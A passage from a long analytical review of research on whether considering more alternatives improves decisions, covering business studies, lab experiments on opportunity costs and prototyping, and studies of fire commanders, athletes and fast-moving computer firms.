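The result for four options (three alternatives, if one of the four is the status quo) also limits the advice. Under the theory's simple assumptions, a third alternative helps less than the second did but doesn't make the choice worse. The firm's managers may have considered more options when a problem was especially difficult, or a few cases may have turned out badly by chance. Either way, the study supports going from one alternative to two but doesn't support adding more.

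The ratio of six is imprecise because the study covered only 83 decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 of 40 decisions with one alternative earned the top rating, compared with 13 of the other 43. The shares are 5 and 30 percent, a sixfold difference. If the managers had given the top rating to just two more of the 40, the ratio would have been three. Sampling error in this example leaves a range from about 1.5 to 25. These figures would be fairly good evidence of some advantage, but not of its size.

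Because all the decisions came from the same company, differences between well-run and badly run companies can't explain the result. But the firm may have given some decisions more staff, money and attention, and these would tend to have both more options and better results. One management team's habits are also a narrow basis for advising other firms.

### A survey of chief executives

*How Do CEOs Make Strategy?* (Yang, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) is a larger and more recent survey that measures something close to the Heaths' advice. The researchers interviewed 262 chief executives and other senior leaders of manufacturing firms in the United States, Canada and Britain, all alumni of Harvard Business School. They count *Decisive* among the many popular works of advice on decisions, and they found little consensus in that literature.

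Each telephone interview took about an hour. To keep the conversation on actual practice, the interviewers asked each executive for three strategic changes from the past five years and returned to them throughout. When an answer suggested a careful process, the interviewers asked for details, which made it harder to bluff. Two people independently scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each of 14 practices, without telling the executive, and then agreed on a final score.

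One of the 14 practices is exploring alternatives. A firm scored well if it had a routine for generating new strategic alternatives and collecting similar information on the feasibility and benefits of each. The score reflects this routine, not the number of alternatives, so a firm whose staff always prepare two well-documented options could score higher than one whose executive always thinks of three informally. The score still comes closer to measuring live alternatives than a simple count does, because a firm must study each option properly to score well.

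Yang and colleagues relate performance to the combined score for all 14 practices and to the score's three main parts, but not to alternatives separately. A firm one standard deviation higher on the combined score had 1.9 times as many employees. In US census data, which don't rely on executives' reports, the ratio was 1.6, and employment at higher-scoring firms also grew faster, by about 4.7 percent a year. Over five years the difference in growth was 9.5 percent, much less than five years at that rate would produce.

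The more structured firms also took 28 percent longer to reach a decision. The part of the score that includes exploring alternatives accounted for this delay. These firms did not take longer to carry out their decisions, and they made 13 percent more decisions.

Yang and colleagues say that these are correlations. Structured decisions may help firms grow, but a firm with thousands of employees also needs procedures that the founder of a small one can do without. Listed companies also had higher scores, perhaps because they have to justify their strategy to investors. The paper's one piece of causal evidence concerns education. In 1983 Harvard replaced a course on general management with Michael Porter's course on analysing competition. Decades later, graduates from just after the change were more deliberate about which markets to compete in and less systematic about carrying out strategies.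 This suggests that people can learn to decide differently, which would matter to anyone hoping to teach the Heaths' method, but it doesn't show whether firms do better when their leaders explore more alternatives.

### Did the extra options cause the success?

In Nutt's cases, good practices occurred together. His book describes a fast-growing firm whose vice president took an angry call from an important customer about late deliveries. The customer said a well-run company would have an up-to-date production planning system. The vice president asked whom to hire, and hired that person the same day. The new manager copied the methods of his previous job and sent colleagues memos telling them what to do. The shortages continued, because their real cause was that orders passed through too many layers of management.

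This firm considered only one option, but it also set no target, didn't investigate the complaint, and imposed the plan on people who then resented it. A second alternative might not have helped, because any two candidates or planning systems the vice president compared would have rested on the same mistaken diagnosis. A researcher would still count the case as another failure with a single alternative.

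Nutt's figures allow a rough test of how much the rest of the bundle could explain. By his definition, managers who imposed a solution considered no other, so the decisions with multiple options, at most 71, must all be among the 133 that began with an objective or an intervention. Of those 133 decisions, 75 percent lasted two years, compared with 56 percent of the 223 imposed solutions. If the number of options made no difference within either group, the 71 decisions with multiple options would have a success rate of 75 percent. The other 285 (62 that began with an objective or an intervention, plus the 223 imposed solutions) would have a rate of 60 percent.

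The gap would be 15 points even if the extra options contributed nothing, and Nutt reported a gap of 14. Using the lower figure of 66 percent from his table of search tactics would reduce the gap to 9 points. Starting with a clear aim could therefore account for most or all of the advantage he attributed to multiple options.

It's also possible that a clear aim works because it leads managers to look at more options, as Nutt believes. If so, the calculation attributes the effect of the options to the objectives. Managers had set an aim in all 133 decisions. Of the 59 in which they copied one organisation or searched once, 54 percent were in full use. Of the 30 in which they combined several organisations' practices or searched repeatedly, 85 percent were in full use. This is the best evidence in the article that a wider search helps by itself.

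The 26 interventions weaken the evidence for wide searches. They had a 92 percent rate of full use, so they could explain the high rate among the 30 wide searches if most of them were in that group. Such an overlap is plausible because comparing one's own performance with that of respected organisations is a natural first step towards combining their practices. The article doesn't show how many of the interventions were among the wide searches.

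Organisations fully used 73 percent of decisions when managers had involved the people affected, 47 percent when managers relied on persuasion, and 35 percent when they issued an order. This also makes it harder to isolate the effect of having several options. A manager who invites a dozen colleagues to discuss a problem will probably hear several proposals, and those colleagues will be more willing to carry out the result. Their involvement may therefore explain more of the higher rate of use than the number of options does.

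The type of decision can also affect both how managers decide and how well the decision turns out. *The Role of Broader Context in Shaping the Rationality of Strategic Decision* (Thanos and Papadakis, 2009) examined 143 strategic decisions and found that features of the decision itself most influenced how rational the process was. A hospital buying a scanner can compare several manufacturers and see their machines at work in other hospitals, while a hospital merging two departments has fewer models to compare and risks upsetting more people. If purchases come with more alternatives and also succeed more often, the number of alternatives will be associated with success even if comparing them doesn't help. Nutt reports that his results varied little between types of decision, which counts against this explanation, though his seven types are broad.

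Thanos and Papadakis also single out past performance, the size of the firm and the education of its top managers. The role of past performance means that success could come before the options. A firm that has done well can pay for consultants and pilot projects and take more time, so it has more options for its next decision. The same money helps it cope with whatever goes wrong afterwards.

Hindsight is a risk in both main studies, but a greater one in the German study, where managers judged their own decisions after eight years of consequences. Nutt asked about current decisions and came back two years later, so the final result can't have influenced the original account of what the managers did. Early signs of success or trouble may have, since a manager whose project has started well may remember a more orderly search than took place.

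Other biases make multiple options look less effective than they are. Managers with a large, uncertain problem have more reason to search widely, but such problems are also more likely to end badly. This may have happened with the four-option decisions in Germany. Managers who find an excellent first alternative have good reason to stop looking, and stopping is optimal in Weitzman's model. The whether-or-not decisions would then include many of the easiest successes, so the true benefit of a second alternative could be larger than the 14 points in Nutt's data.

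## Experiments on comparing options

Experiments avoid most of the biases in the business studies because researchers randomly assign people to compare several options or consider only one. On average, the two groups are therefore equally able and have equally hard problems and equal resources. But the decisions are usually small, and most of the people making them are students, shoppers or paid survey respondents.

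### Other uses for the money

Frederick, Novemsky, Wang and colleagues ran the best-known test of opportunity cost neglect in "Opportunity Cost Neglect" (2009). They asked people whether they would buy a DVD on special offer for $14.99. Some participants chose between buying it and not buying it. The others had the same choice, but the second option added that they could keep the money for other purchases. This reminder cut the share who would buy from 75 to 55 percent. In a second study, a similar reminder cut it from 73 to 37 percent. Everyone knows that unspent money can buy something else, so the reminders should have changed the answers only if some people hadn't been thinking about it.

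Both groups weighed one purchase against the status quo. The reminder described the status quo more fully to one group but did not add an alternative. The experiment suggests that people often have only a vague idea of what they give up by saying yes, but it doesn't test whether a second definite proposal helps. The Heaths offered a definite alternative when they suggested ten new salespeople to the founders of Mixed Chicks, who could have costed that proposal and compared it with a lawsuit.

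Later experiments found a much smaller effect. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) pooled 39 experiments with 14,005 observations. It measured the effect in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. The original experiments had values between 0.45 and 0.85. The average for all 39 was 0.22, or 0.16 without the original ones.

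If half of a group would buy something without a reminder, an effect of 0.22 means that about 40 percent would buy it with one. For the DVD, the share would fall from 75 to about 67 percent, not to 55. Most people would give the same answer either way. Maguire and colleagues also report that 148 people would choose the highlighted option for every 100 who would have chosen it otherwise. That overstates the effect, because 1.48 is an odds ratio. If 50 people in 100 declined without a reminder, about 60 would decline with one, not 74.

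Small samples probably exaggerated the early results. Two tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings, found signs of it in the full set of experiments but not when the original experiments were excluded. The remaining effect is small and mostly concerns imaginary purchases. Of the 39 experiments, 21 were about shopping and only one involved real choices. Public policy is closer to organisational decisions because the money belongs to someone else. One policy study found no effect, one found a large effect on recommended criminal punishments, and one found a moderate effect in decisions about health programmes, with participants who included experts in healthcare decisions.

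Scarcity doesn't seem to stop people from neglecting opportunity costs, though some researchers had expected that people with little money would already be thinking about what else it could buy. Plantinga and colleagues, in *Evidence for Opportunity Cost Neglect in the Poor* (2018), found that reminding people of other uses for their money reduced willingness to buy just as much among those with low incomes as among those with higher ones. A company with too few security engineers may therefore still assign them to one project without considering that another needs them.

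People also notice some opportunity costs more readily than others. Read, Olivola and Hardisty (2016) found that people choosing between a small reward soon and a larger one later pay more attention to what they lose by waiting than to what they lose by taking the early reward. A company deciding when to launch a product could make the same mistake, since next quarter's forecast includes the revenue lost by waiting but not the benefits of a better product a year later.

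Most of these experiments have no independent measure of a good choice, and buying less doesn't necessarily mean deciding better. A reminder could even make people overcorrect. According to Maguire and colleagues, one study found that older people became more willing to spend after a reminder, and other researchers have argued that people facing constraints exaggerate what they are giving up. By contrast, Northcraft and Neale (1986), in *Opportunity Costs and the Framing of Resource Allocation Decisions*, compared decisions about troubled projects with what a cost-benefit analysis would recommend. Someone who ignores other uses for the money sees a choice between quitting, which brings a certain loss, and continuing, which might lose more or nothing at all. When the researchers made the opportunity costs more explicit, decisions moved closer to the cost-benefit recommendation.

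### Options side by side

The reminder about the DVD made people say no more often, but spelling out the status quo can also make them say yes. Prinsloo, Barasz and John (2022), in *Opportunity Neglect*, studied offers with a low chance of success and little or no cost. In one experiment, they offered some people a free gamble with a 1 percent chance of winning $99, and others a free gamble with a 99 percent chance of winning $1. Both gambles are worth 99 cents on average. Young (2022) reports in *People avoid unlikely opportunities, even when taking the chance costs nothing* that 40 percent turned down the first gamble and only 1.4 percent the second. In another experiment, the answer was already set to "yes", and 22 percent of those offered a 1 percent chance of winning $1 switched it to "no".

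A yes-or-no question can lead people to judge a 1 percent chance of success on its own, although it is plainly better than the zero percent chance they get by refusing. *Opportunity Neglect* reports seven studies. In the last two, fewer people rejected the offer when the researchers pointed out that rejecting it meant choosing a zero chance of success. As with the DVD, people gained no new alternative and only came to see the status quo as an option with its own consequences.

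The psychologist Christopher Hsee compared one alternative with two by asking people how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered more, on average, for the intact dictionary. People who saw both offered far more for the one with 20,000 entries. Hsee argues that a person who sees only one dictionary can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but can tell that a torn cover is bad.

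This is the clearest experimental reason to want a second alternative, because here the comparison gives people information they lack. A board told that a filter blocks 94 percent of dangerous requests may not know whether that is good. If a second filter blocks 99 percent, the board has a standard for judging the first. But comparison can also draw attention to differences that won't matter later. Two televisions side by side in a shop may differ visibly in brightness, though a buyer would be equally happy with either one at home.

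People can also combine separate decisions or take them one at a time, which psychologists call choice bracketing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a famous example in 1981. They asked people to make two choices:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000;
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000.

In one experiment, people chose between a certain gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. They also chose between a certain loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two options that most people rejected give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. Hardly anyone notices this until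 they add the choices together.

Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated seven earlier bracketing studies with 896 Americans, after a journal had approved their plan. They found support for six of the seven, with large effects in four. In a simple two-by-two comparison, effects of that size would mean that about 35 percent of one group and 65 percent of the other picked a given option. They also added conditions to two of the studies to widen the range of bracketing, but the added conditions made no difference, and they concluded that researchers need to define bracketing better.

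Realistic conditions may weaken some of these effects. In laboratory experiments, people tend to take fewer risks when they review their investments frequently. Beshears and colleagues (2017) tested this with more realistic returns and longer periods, and paid participants more than $200,000 in total. Their results suggest that the behaviour may not be common under those conditions. Research on bracketing also provides little evidence about how many alternatives each decision needs, because bracketing concerns how many decisions people consider together. It gives more support to the practice Sibony described, in which head office saw several units' proposals at once.

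### Designing in parallel

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the options. Most organisations have to create their own, which takes time they could spend improving their first idea. Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, tested whether it is better to work on several ideas at once. They had 33 people design web advertisements for a student-run magazine. None was a professional designer, though 14 had some experience.

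Each participant made five prototypes and a final advertisement, with the same time for each step. An experimenter picked three comments on each prototype from a prepared list of about 50. Seventeen people worked in series and received comments after each prototype. The other 16 worked in parallel. They made three prototypes before they saw any comments, then two more before the next comments, and then the final advertisement.

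The researchers ran the final advertisements on the social network MySpace for 15 days. For the first five days, the site showed the two groups' work about equally often. The parallel group's advertisements drew 44 clicks from 79,800 showings, and the serial group's drew 26 from 79,658. Over the whole campaign, the parallel group's advertisements drew 445 clicks per million showings and the serial group's drew 398. The rates were closer after the fifth day, at 431 and 411. By then the site was showing successful advertisements more often, which would have reduced the effect of weak ones on both groups' rates. Seven magazine editors and advertising professionals, who did not know which group had made which advertisement, gave the parallel group an average of 24.4 points out of 50 and the serial group 21.7.

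These results are less certain than the thousands of times the advertisements were shown would imply, because one striking image can attract many clicks. The sample size is effectively 33, the number of designers. The analysis of the ratings treated seven opinions of one advertisement as if they were about seven different advertisements, and even then the difference was only just statistically significant.

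It's also unclear why the parallel group did better. Its prototypes were more varied, but designers with more varied prototypes did not get more clicks or higher ratings. Experienced designers made better advertisements than novices, though their prototypes were less varied. Reactions to criticism may have mattered more. In interviews, 8 of the 17 serial designers described the comments as negative, while none of the 16 parallel designers did. Dow and colleagues suggest that people with only one design take criticism of it as criticism of themselves. A manager with a single proposal might react the same way.

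*Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* (Murphy, Floresca and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar experiment with physical objects. Over seven weeks, 46 first-year engineering students designed a device powered by rubber bands to launch a foam ball into a target of plastic cups ten feet away. Each student submitted designs for two prototypes and a final version, and the researchers had each one printed in plastic. Half of the students received and tested their first prototype before designing the second, while the other half designed both before they could test either. Nobody received expert advice on how good the designs were.

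Nine of the 23 students who worked in parallel scored points in the final competition, compared with 3 of the 23 who worked in series, even though the parallel group had only one round of learning from tests and the serial group had two. Murphy and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.044). An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p = 0.09. If one more student in the serial group had scored, the first result would have been insignificant too.

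The students in the parallel group did not recognize their advantage, and many would have preferred to work in series. Students in the serial group were more likely to think their method had helped them. People's opinions of a decision process can therefore be a poor guide to how well it works, which is another reason to be cautious about the German managers' ratings of their own decisions.

The two experiments varied whether participants committed themselves to several ideas before learning how the first one had done. Neither tested a longer list at the moment of choice, since Dow's designers all had five prototypes with comments when they began the final advertisement, and Murphy's students all had two tested devices. The experiments therefore support developing options at the same time, as Nelson proposed for aircraft, more than they support adding another option to a memo. In an earlier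 experiment by Dow and colleagues, in which people built containers to protect a falling egg, working in parallel made no difference. Murphy and colleagues attribute this result to chance details of construction, such as loose tape.

A requirement to develop several options can fail because people don't follow it. Neeley and colleagues (2013), as Murphy and colleagues recount, told some students to build up to five designs at once, but many built only one. Those who built several did better. They also reported feeling short of time and dissatisfied with their first designs. But they may have been better designers to begin with. Any comparison between people who follow such a rule and people who ignore it has this weakness, as do Nutt's data.

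### Founders who test their ideas

Trials with the founders of new companies involve real money and last for months. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combines four randomised trials with 759 firms in Italy and Britain. All the founders took a course on developing a business idea. Half also learned to treat the idea as a scientist treats a theory. They had to explain why it should work, derive predictions that could turn out wrong, test these on potential customers, and decide in advance what result would count against the idea.

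Suppose a founder plans to sell meal kits to office workers because she thinks they have no time to shop. Without the extra training, she might ask twenty friends whether they like the kits. With the training, she would first find out whether office workers lack time to shop, and might decide to drop the plan if fewer than half do. If they have time but hate planning meals, she could sell weekly menus instead.

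The founders with this training were more likely to abandon their ideas. They were also more likely to make one or a few major changes of course, rather than none or many. The first result concerns better-informed whether-or-not decisions, since a founder can test one idea and drop it without ever thinking of a second business. The second is more relevant to alternatives, because the menus are a real alternative to the kits. But the founder finds them after the first idea has failed, as in Weitzman's search, and never has to compare the two side by side.

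The training taught founders to consider that their theory might be wrong and another might be right. This may be why they changed course more sensibly, but we can't tell from the trials, because they didn't assign some founders to compare two ideas and others to test one. The trials are good evidence for testing an idea against a standard set in advance, which would help a company with one proposal as much as a company with four.

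### A critic or a rival plan

If much of the benefit comes from testing, a good critic might improve a decision as much as a second proposal would. Researchers who study group decisions have compared the two directly. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the group's plan but doesn't have to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, part of the group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and then the two sides debate.

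Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared these procedures with ordinary discussion to reach a consensus. They gave groups of business students a company's strategic problem, and judges rated the groups' recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Both procedures led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. The rival plan brought out better assumptions than the critic did, but the recommendations did not clearly differ in quality. The consensus groups, however, were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more willing to work together again.

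Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments found that groups with a devil's advocate did better than those that received only an expert's recommendation. The advantage was less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which a group also considers an opposing plan. These experiments offer little reason to think that people need a second plan to question the first.

In theory, a rival plan should often be worth more than a critic. Suppose again that an alternative's true value follows a standard normal distribution and the status quo is worth 0. If the error in the managers' estimate has the same variance as the true value, they gain 0.28 on average by choosing between one alternative and the status quo. A perfect critic, who removes all the error, raises this to 0.40. A second, independent alternative with an equally poor estimate raises it to 0.48. But if the two alternatives have a correlation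 of 0.9, the second raises the average gain only to about 0.34, so the perfect critic helps more.

That may partly explain why the experiments do not favour rival plans. Students who have an hour to write a counterplan may produce one that is weaker than the first or differs from it only superficially. A critic only has to find a flaw, and the group may then improve its plan in response. A simple calculation with fixed options leaves out this improvement. But if a critic shows that the only plan won't work, the group is left with the status quo, however bad that is. For example, if the AI company's engineers discover that users can remove the block on the model's dangerous ability, somebody still has to work out how to vet customers.

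Both procedures also depend on people who may not believe what they are arguing. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with someone playing devil's advocate. The result is relevant to sham alternatives too, since an executive who has to write a rival plan that nobody wants is also arguing for a position without believing in it.

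The lower satisfaction in Schweiger's conflict groups affects how to interpret Nutt's use rate. A fierce debate could improve a decision but lower its use rate if people become less willing to carry it out. A company might avoid some of this problem by asking people outside the team to write the criticism, though outsiders would know less about the plan.

### Too many options

Some experiments suggest that more options can make people choose worse, or not at all. In the best-known one, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a grocery shop with either 24 or 6 kinds of jam. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 percent of those who stopped bought a jar, compared with 30 percent at the smaller display.

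Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled 50 published and unpublished experiments on choice overload, with 5,036 participants, and found an average effect close to zero. But the results varied widely. Having more options made people less likely to choose or less satisfied in some experiments and had the opposite effect in others. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) found that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they want to choose with as little effort as possible.

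All but the last of those conditions may hold for a company deciding what to do with a dangerous technology. Its options differ in many ways, and its directors may never have considered how much profit they would give up to prevent a small risk of disaster. But most overload experiments compare a handful of options with dozens, so they don't show that directors who can handle one alternative will struggle with two or three, particularly if they have staff to help and several weeks to decide.

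An experiment by Tversky and Shafir (1992) is more relevant because it increased the number of alternatives from one to two. They asked students to imagine a one-day sale with a popular Sony CD player at a low price. Two-thirds would buy it, and one-third would wait to learn more. When the shop also had a better Aiwa player at a higher but still very low price, 27 percent chose each player and 46 percent would wait. The second good option made it harder to choose either. If the students had simply picked what they liked best, adding the Aiwa could not have made waiting more popular.

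In another version, the second player was an inferior Aiwa at its regular price. Almost nobody wanted it, but the share who would buy the Sony rose to 73 percent, and the share who would wait fell to 24 percent. The Aiwa acted as a sham alternative, giving people a reason to buy the Sony but no information about whether they needed a CD player. A manager could use the same effect to win approval for a favourite plan, even under a rule that requires two alternatives.

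Whether waiting is a mistake depends on the decision. A shopper who leaves without a CD player misses a bargain, but directors who postpone an irreversible decision may learn something that changes their minds. If a rival or an attacker won't wait, delay could be the worst option. The experiments measure how often people put off choosing, but not whether they were right to do so.

### From shoppers to irreversible decisions

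The experiments are most useful as evidence about attention. People give too little weight to what they are not shown, and they find it hard to judge a figure with nothing to compare it with. There is no obvious reason why directors should be immune, and the healthcare study found a moderate effect in a group that included experts. But organisations can correct individuals' oversights. A finance department will usually point out that the money could be spent elsewhere, so a written reminder may add even less in a boardroom than in a survey.

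Findings from students may apply to decisions about new technologies more than they first appear to. In a mature field, experienced people know which ideas are worth trying, as Dow's better designers apparently did when they made a narrower range of prototypes. Murphy and colleagues expect parallel work to help most when designers don't yet understand how a device will behave. The developers of a new kind of AI model are experts in building models, but they may be close to novices in predicting how millions of people will use one. Studies of decisions under time pressure offer more evidence on how far experience makes up for a lack of comparison.

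The greater difficulty in applying these results to high-stakes decisions is that the people studied could benefit from trying things and noticing what went wrong. Dow's designers could learn from a bad prototype without penalty, Murphy's students could watch the foam ball miss the cups, and a founder who ended a business idea after three months lost only three months. A company can likewise try a filter or a vetting scheme on its own testers, so the results apply fairly well to preparing options. They apply poorly to a release that the company cannot take back, because it can fully test that option only by choosing it.

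Most participants also had no stake in any particular answer. Murphy's students had no sponsor to please and had not spent two years on their first launcher. When the researchers required two prototypes, many students made two different devices, although the rules allowed near-copies. A product chief whose bonus depends on a launch would have reason to submit a near-copy. The experiments show that assigning people to work on several options can help when they want to find the best one, but hardly test what happens when the person preparing the options already has a favourite.

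## Decisions under time pressure

Some of the best evidence against looking for a second alternative comes from people who have only seconds to act. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders, expecting to hear about difficult choices. The commanders hardly ever described choosing between options. They had seen what was happening and done what they thought the situation required.

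### How fire commanders decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders, who averaged 23 years' experience. Each commander described a difficult incident from beginning to end, usually one from the past year. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked about the points where the commander could have acted differently, which gave them 156 decision points across 32 incidents. Commanders often couldn't think of another option, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest one, even one that only a novice would try.

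The commanders compared options at 18 of the 156 decision points, or just under 12 percent. (Elsewhere in the study, the number is 16.) At 127 points, they recognised the situation as typical and took the typical action. At the remaining 11, they faced something unfamiliar and had to invent a response. More than three-quarters of the decisions took less than a minute.

Klein and his colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. A commander who recognises a kind of fire knows at once what matters most, what should happen next and what usually works. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the usual action and looks for problems. The commander goes ahead if the action seems workable, perhaps with changes, and otherwise considers the next one. At one car crash, the standard way to free the trapped driver was to pry the metal apart with a hydraulic tool.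 The officer in charge noticed that the crash had severed the roof supports. He imagined his crew pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, went through the plan again, and gave the order, and the crew freed the driver.

A commander can also consider several options in turn without comparing them. One commander had to secure a semi-conscious woman who lay face down across the supports of a highway sign. He rejected the standard harness because it fastens from the front, and a rescue strap for the same reason. He couldn't think of a simple way to adapt the strap, and settled on a ladder belt, all in under a minute. The belt was too big for her, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists, so comparing the options he had thought of at the time would not have led him to the rope.

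Klein and colleagues did not assess whether the commanders' decisions were correct, and they mention some errors. Their study therefore shows how experienced commanders decide, but not whether they would do better by comparing options. The commanders may have forgotten options they considered only briefly. But the interviewers asked about deliberate comparison first and looked for another explanation only when they found no comparison, so their questions probably didn't cause the low figure.

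One fire went differently. An oil pumping station burned for almost a week, and the local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it. They compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points there, or 36 percent. At all the other incidents together, commanders did so at 10 of 134 points, or 7 percent. (The study's text gives 59 percent for the pumping station, which doesn't match its table.)

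Unfamiliarity may not be the only reason for the difference, since the firefighters at the pumping station usually had more time and often decided in groups. Nine of their decisions took more than five minutes, and no decision at any other incident took that long. But comparing options doesn't always take long, since five of the ten comparisons at the other incidents took less than a minute.

### How good the first idea is

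Experiments in sport have measured the quality of the options, which Klein did not. In *Take The First* (2003), Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab tested the rule of thumb that people in a familiar situation should do one of the first things that come to mind. Hepler's *Decision-Making in Sport* (2008) describes the experiment in detail. Johnson and Raab showed 31 video clips of attacks to 85 teenage handball players from Germany and Brazil. After about ten seconds, each clip froze on a player with the ball. The participants named the first action that came to mind, then any other suitable actions, and then chose the best. Handball experts rated each action from 0 to 4.

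The players named 2.3 actions per clip on average. Their earlier ideas were better than their later ones, and they chose their first idea as the best 60 percent of the time. Players who thought mainly about what to do with the ball, such as whether to pass or shoot, named more actions and made worse final choices than players who thought about where to send it. Johnson and Raab concluded that strategies producing fewer options led to better decisions. But they did not tell some players to name one action and others to name three, so the players who named more may have decided worse for other reasons.

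Later studies also found that players named better options first. *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies* (Raab and Johnson, 2007) followed handball players for two years and tracked their eye movements. According to Hepler, the 69 players showed this pattern. *A developmental perspective on option generation and selection* (Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues) found it in a football task with 73 children aged 6 to 13.

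Hepler points out that Johnson and Raab did not put the players under time pressure. First ideas that took players longer to produce were also better than quick ones. Some players may therefore have silently compared several actions and reported the one they preferred as their first idea.

Even if the first idea is usually the best, a second can help. Suppose a player's first idea is worth one standard deviation more than the second on average, and their values are independent. A player who judges both correctly gains 0.20 standard deviations from having the second idea, compared with 0.56 if the two were equally good on average. If the player's errors in judging the ideas are as large as the spread of their true values, and the player picks whichever seems better, the gain falls to 0.04. A player who picked at random would lose 0.50. The second idea is therefore harmful only to people who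 are very bad at judging which of the two is better.

Hepler tested this with 72 people who watched basketball clips. They chose their first idea 70 percent of the time, and earlier ideas were again better than later ones. But they would not have done better on average by stopping at their first idea. People who took their first idea decided faster and felt more confident, though their decisions were no better.

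Chess allows a more precise test because experts and computers can rate each move. In an experiment by Medvegy and colleagues with 34 players, some of them grandmasters, the first moves players thought of were better than their second, and time pressure did not reduce the quality of the best players' moves. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 92 weaker players. For each of four positions, the players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add others, and four minutes to settle on the best.

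These players' first moves were not significantly better than their later ones, and they kept the first move only 37 percent of the time. The stronger players listed more moves than the weaker ones, though Raab and colleagues had expected the opposite. Raab and colleagues write in their summary that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones. Yet experts rated the players' moves an average of 2.32 under time pressure and 2.93 without it, and removing the time pressure improved ratings more in positions requiring immediate tactics than in those requiring long-term planning.

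Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, also studied how much experts gain from slow thought, by giving expert chess players complex positions and varying their thinking time. The players did better with more time, according to eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated?* (2012). This result doesn't show how much comparing moves helps, because a player with more time can also look further ahead along a single line.

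### When experience is a good guide

Expertise thus affects how far people can rely on a first idea. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) reports similar results from two laboratory studies, one about basketball and the other about telling genuine designer handbags from fakes. In both, intuition did better relative to analysis when people knew the subject well.

But years in a job don't always produce this kind of expertise. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, write that people need immediate, accurate feedback to develop it, and that experience can provide such feedback only if the task is predictable. They cite a 2009 article that Klein wrote with Daniel Kahneman, who was known for studying errors of judgement. The two had expected to disagree, but both concluded that people can trust intuition when the environment is regular and they have had the chance to learn its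 patterns. They also warned that feeling sure is not a reliable sign of being right.

Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well. At a fire in a plastics factory, one of Klein's commanders aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. He knew the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the fire. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was further inside. An experienced commander has been to hundreds of burning houses, and at each one learned within minutes whether an idea was right.

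A company deciding whether to release a new kind of AI model gets much worse feedback. It may learn of misuse months later or not at all, and it never sees what would have happened if it had restricted access instead. Each model may also have abilities that the last one lacked, and criminals change their methods when a safeguard stops them. Even a long record of success may mislead an executive, because most releases with a small chance of disaster go well.

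People can learn to make some decisions about new technology well through practice and feedback. An engineer who has restored hundreds of crashed servers found out quickly whether each repair worked, so the engineer's first idea about the next crash is probably good. The same engineer may feel just as sure that the public can use a new model safely, but has had no comparable chance to learn whether such judgments are right.

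### Computer firms that compared and moved faster

Klein's commanders decided quickly by not comparing options, but Kathleen Eisenhardt of Stanford found that company executives who decided quickly did compare them. Her paper *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989) covered eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when new technology and the arrival of IBM were changing the industry. The researchers interviewed every member of each firm's top management team and asked mainly about events, such as what each executive had done and when.

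One study traced ten major decisions, such as which product to make next or whether to form an alliance. It timed each one from the first deliberate step, such as calling a meeting, to the commitment to act. Decisions took an average of 2.8 months at four fast firms and 14 months at four slow ones. The fast teams generally considered several alternatives at once, while most of the slow teams looked for a second alternative only after the first had failed.

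Eisenhardt gives several reasons why comparing alternatives in parallel saves time. Executives, like the people in Hsee's dictionary study, find an alternative easier to judge next to another, and comparing several makes them more confident that they haven't missed a better one. They also become less attached to any single plan, so they drop it sooner when they get bad news. The teams that decided fast analysed each alternative quickly, while the slow teams spent months studying one in depth. At a firm she calls Alpha, the chief executive worked alone on one product idea for most of a year. His team considered another only after he presented the first and they all opposed it.

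Parallel work also provides a fallback. A firm she calls Zap needed money, so it negotiated with several possible partners while also pursuing bank loans, venture capital and a public share offering. When its preferred partner withdrew, the president quickly made a deal with the second choice, and the whole decision took three months. Another firm, Presidential, explored one product for nine months. When that plan collapsed, the firm had no replacement and needed five more months to find one.

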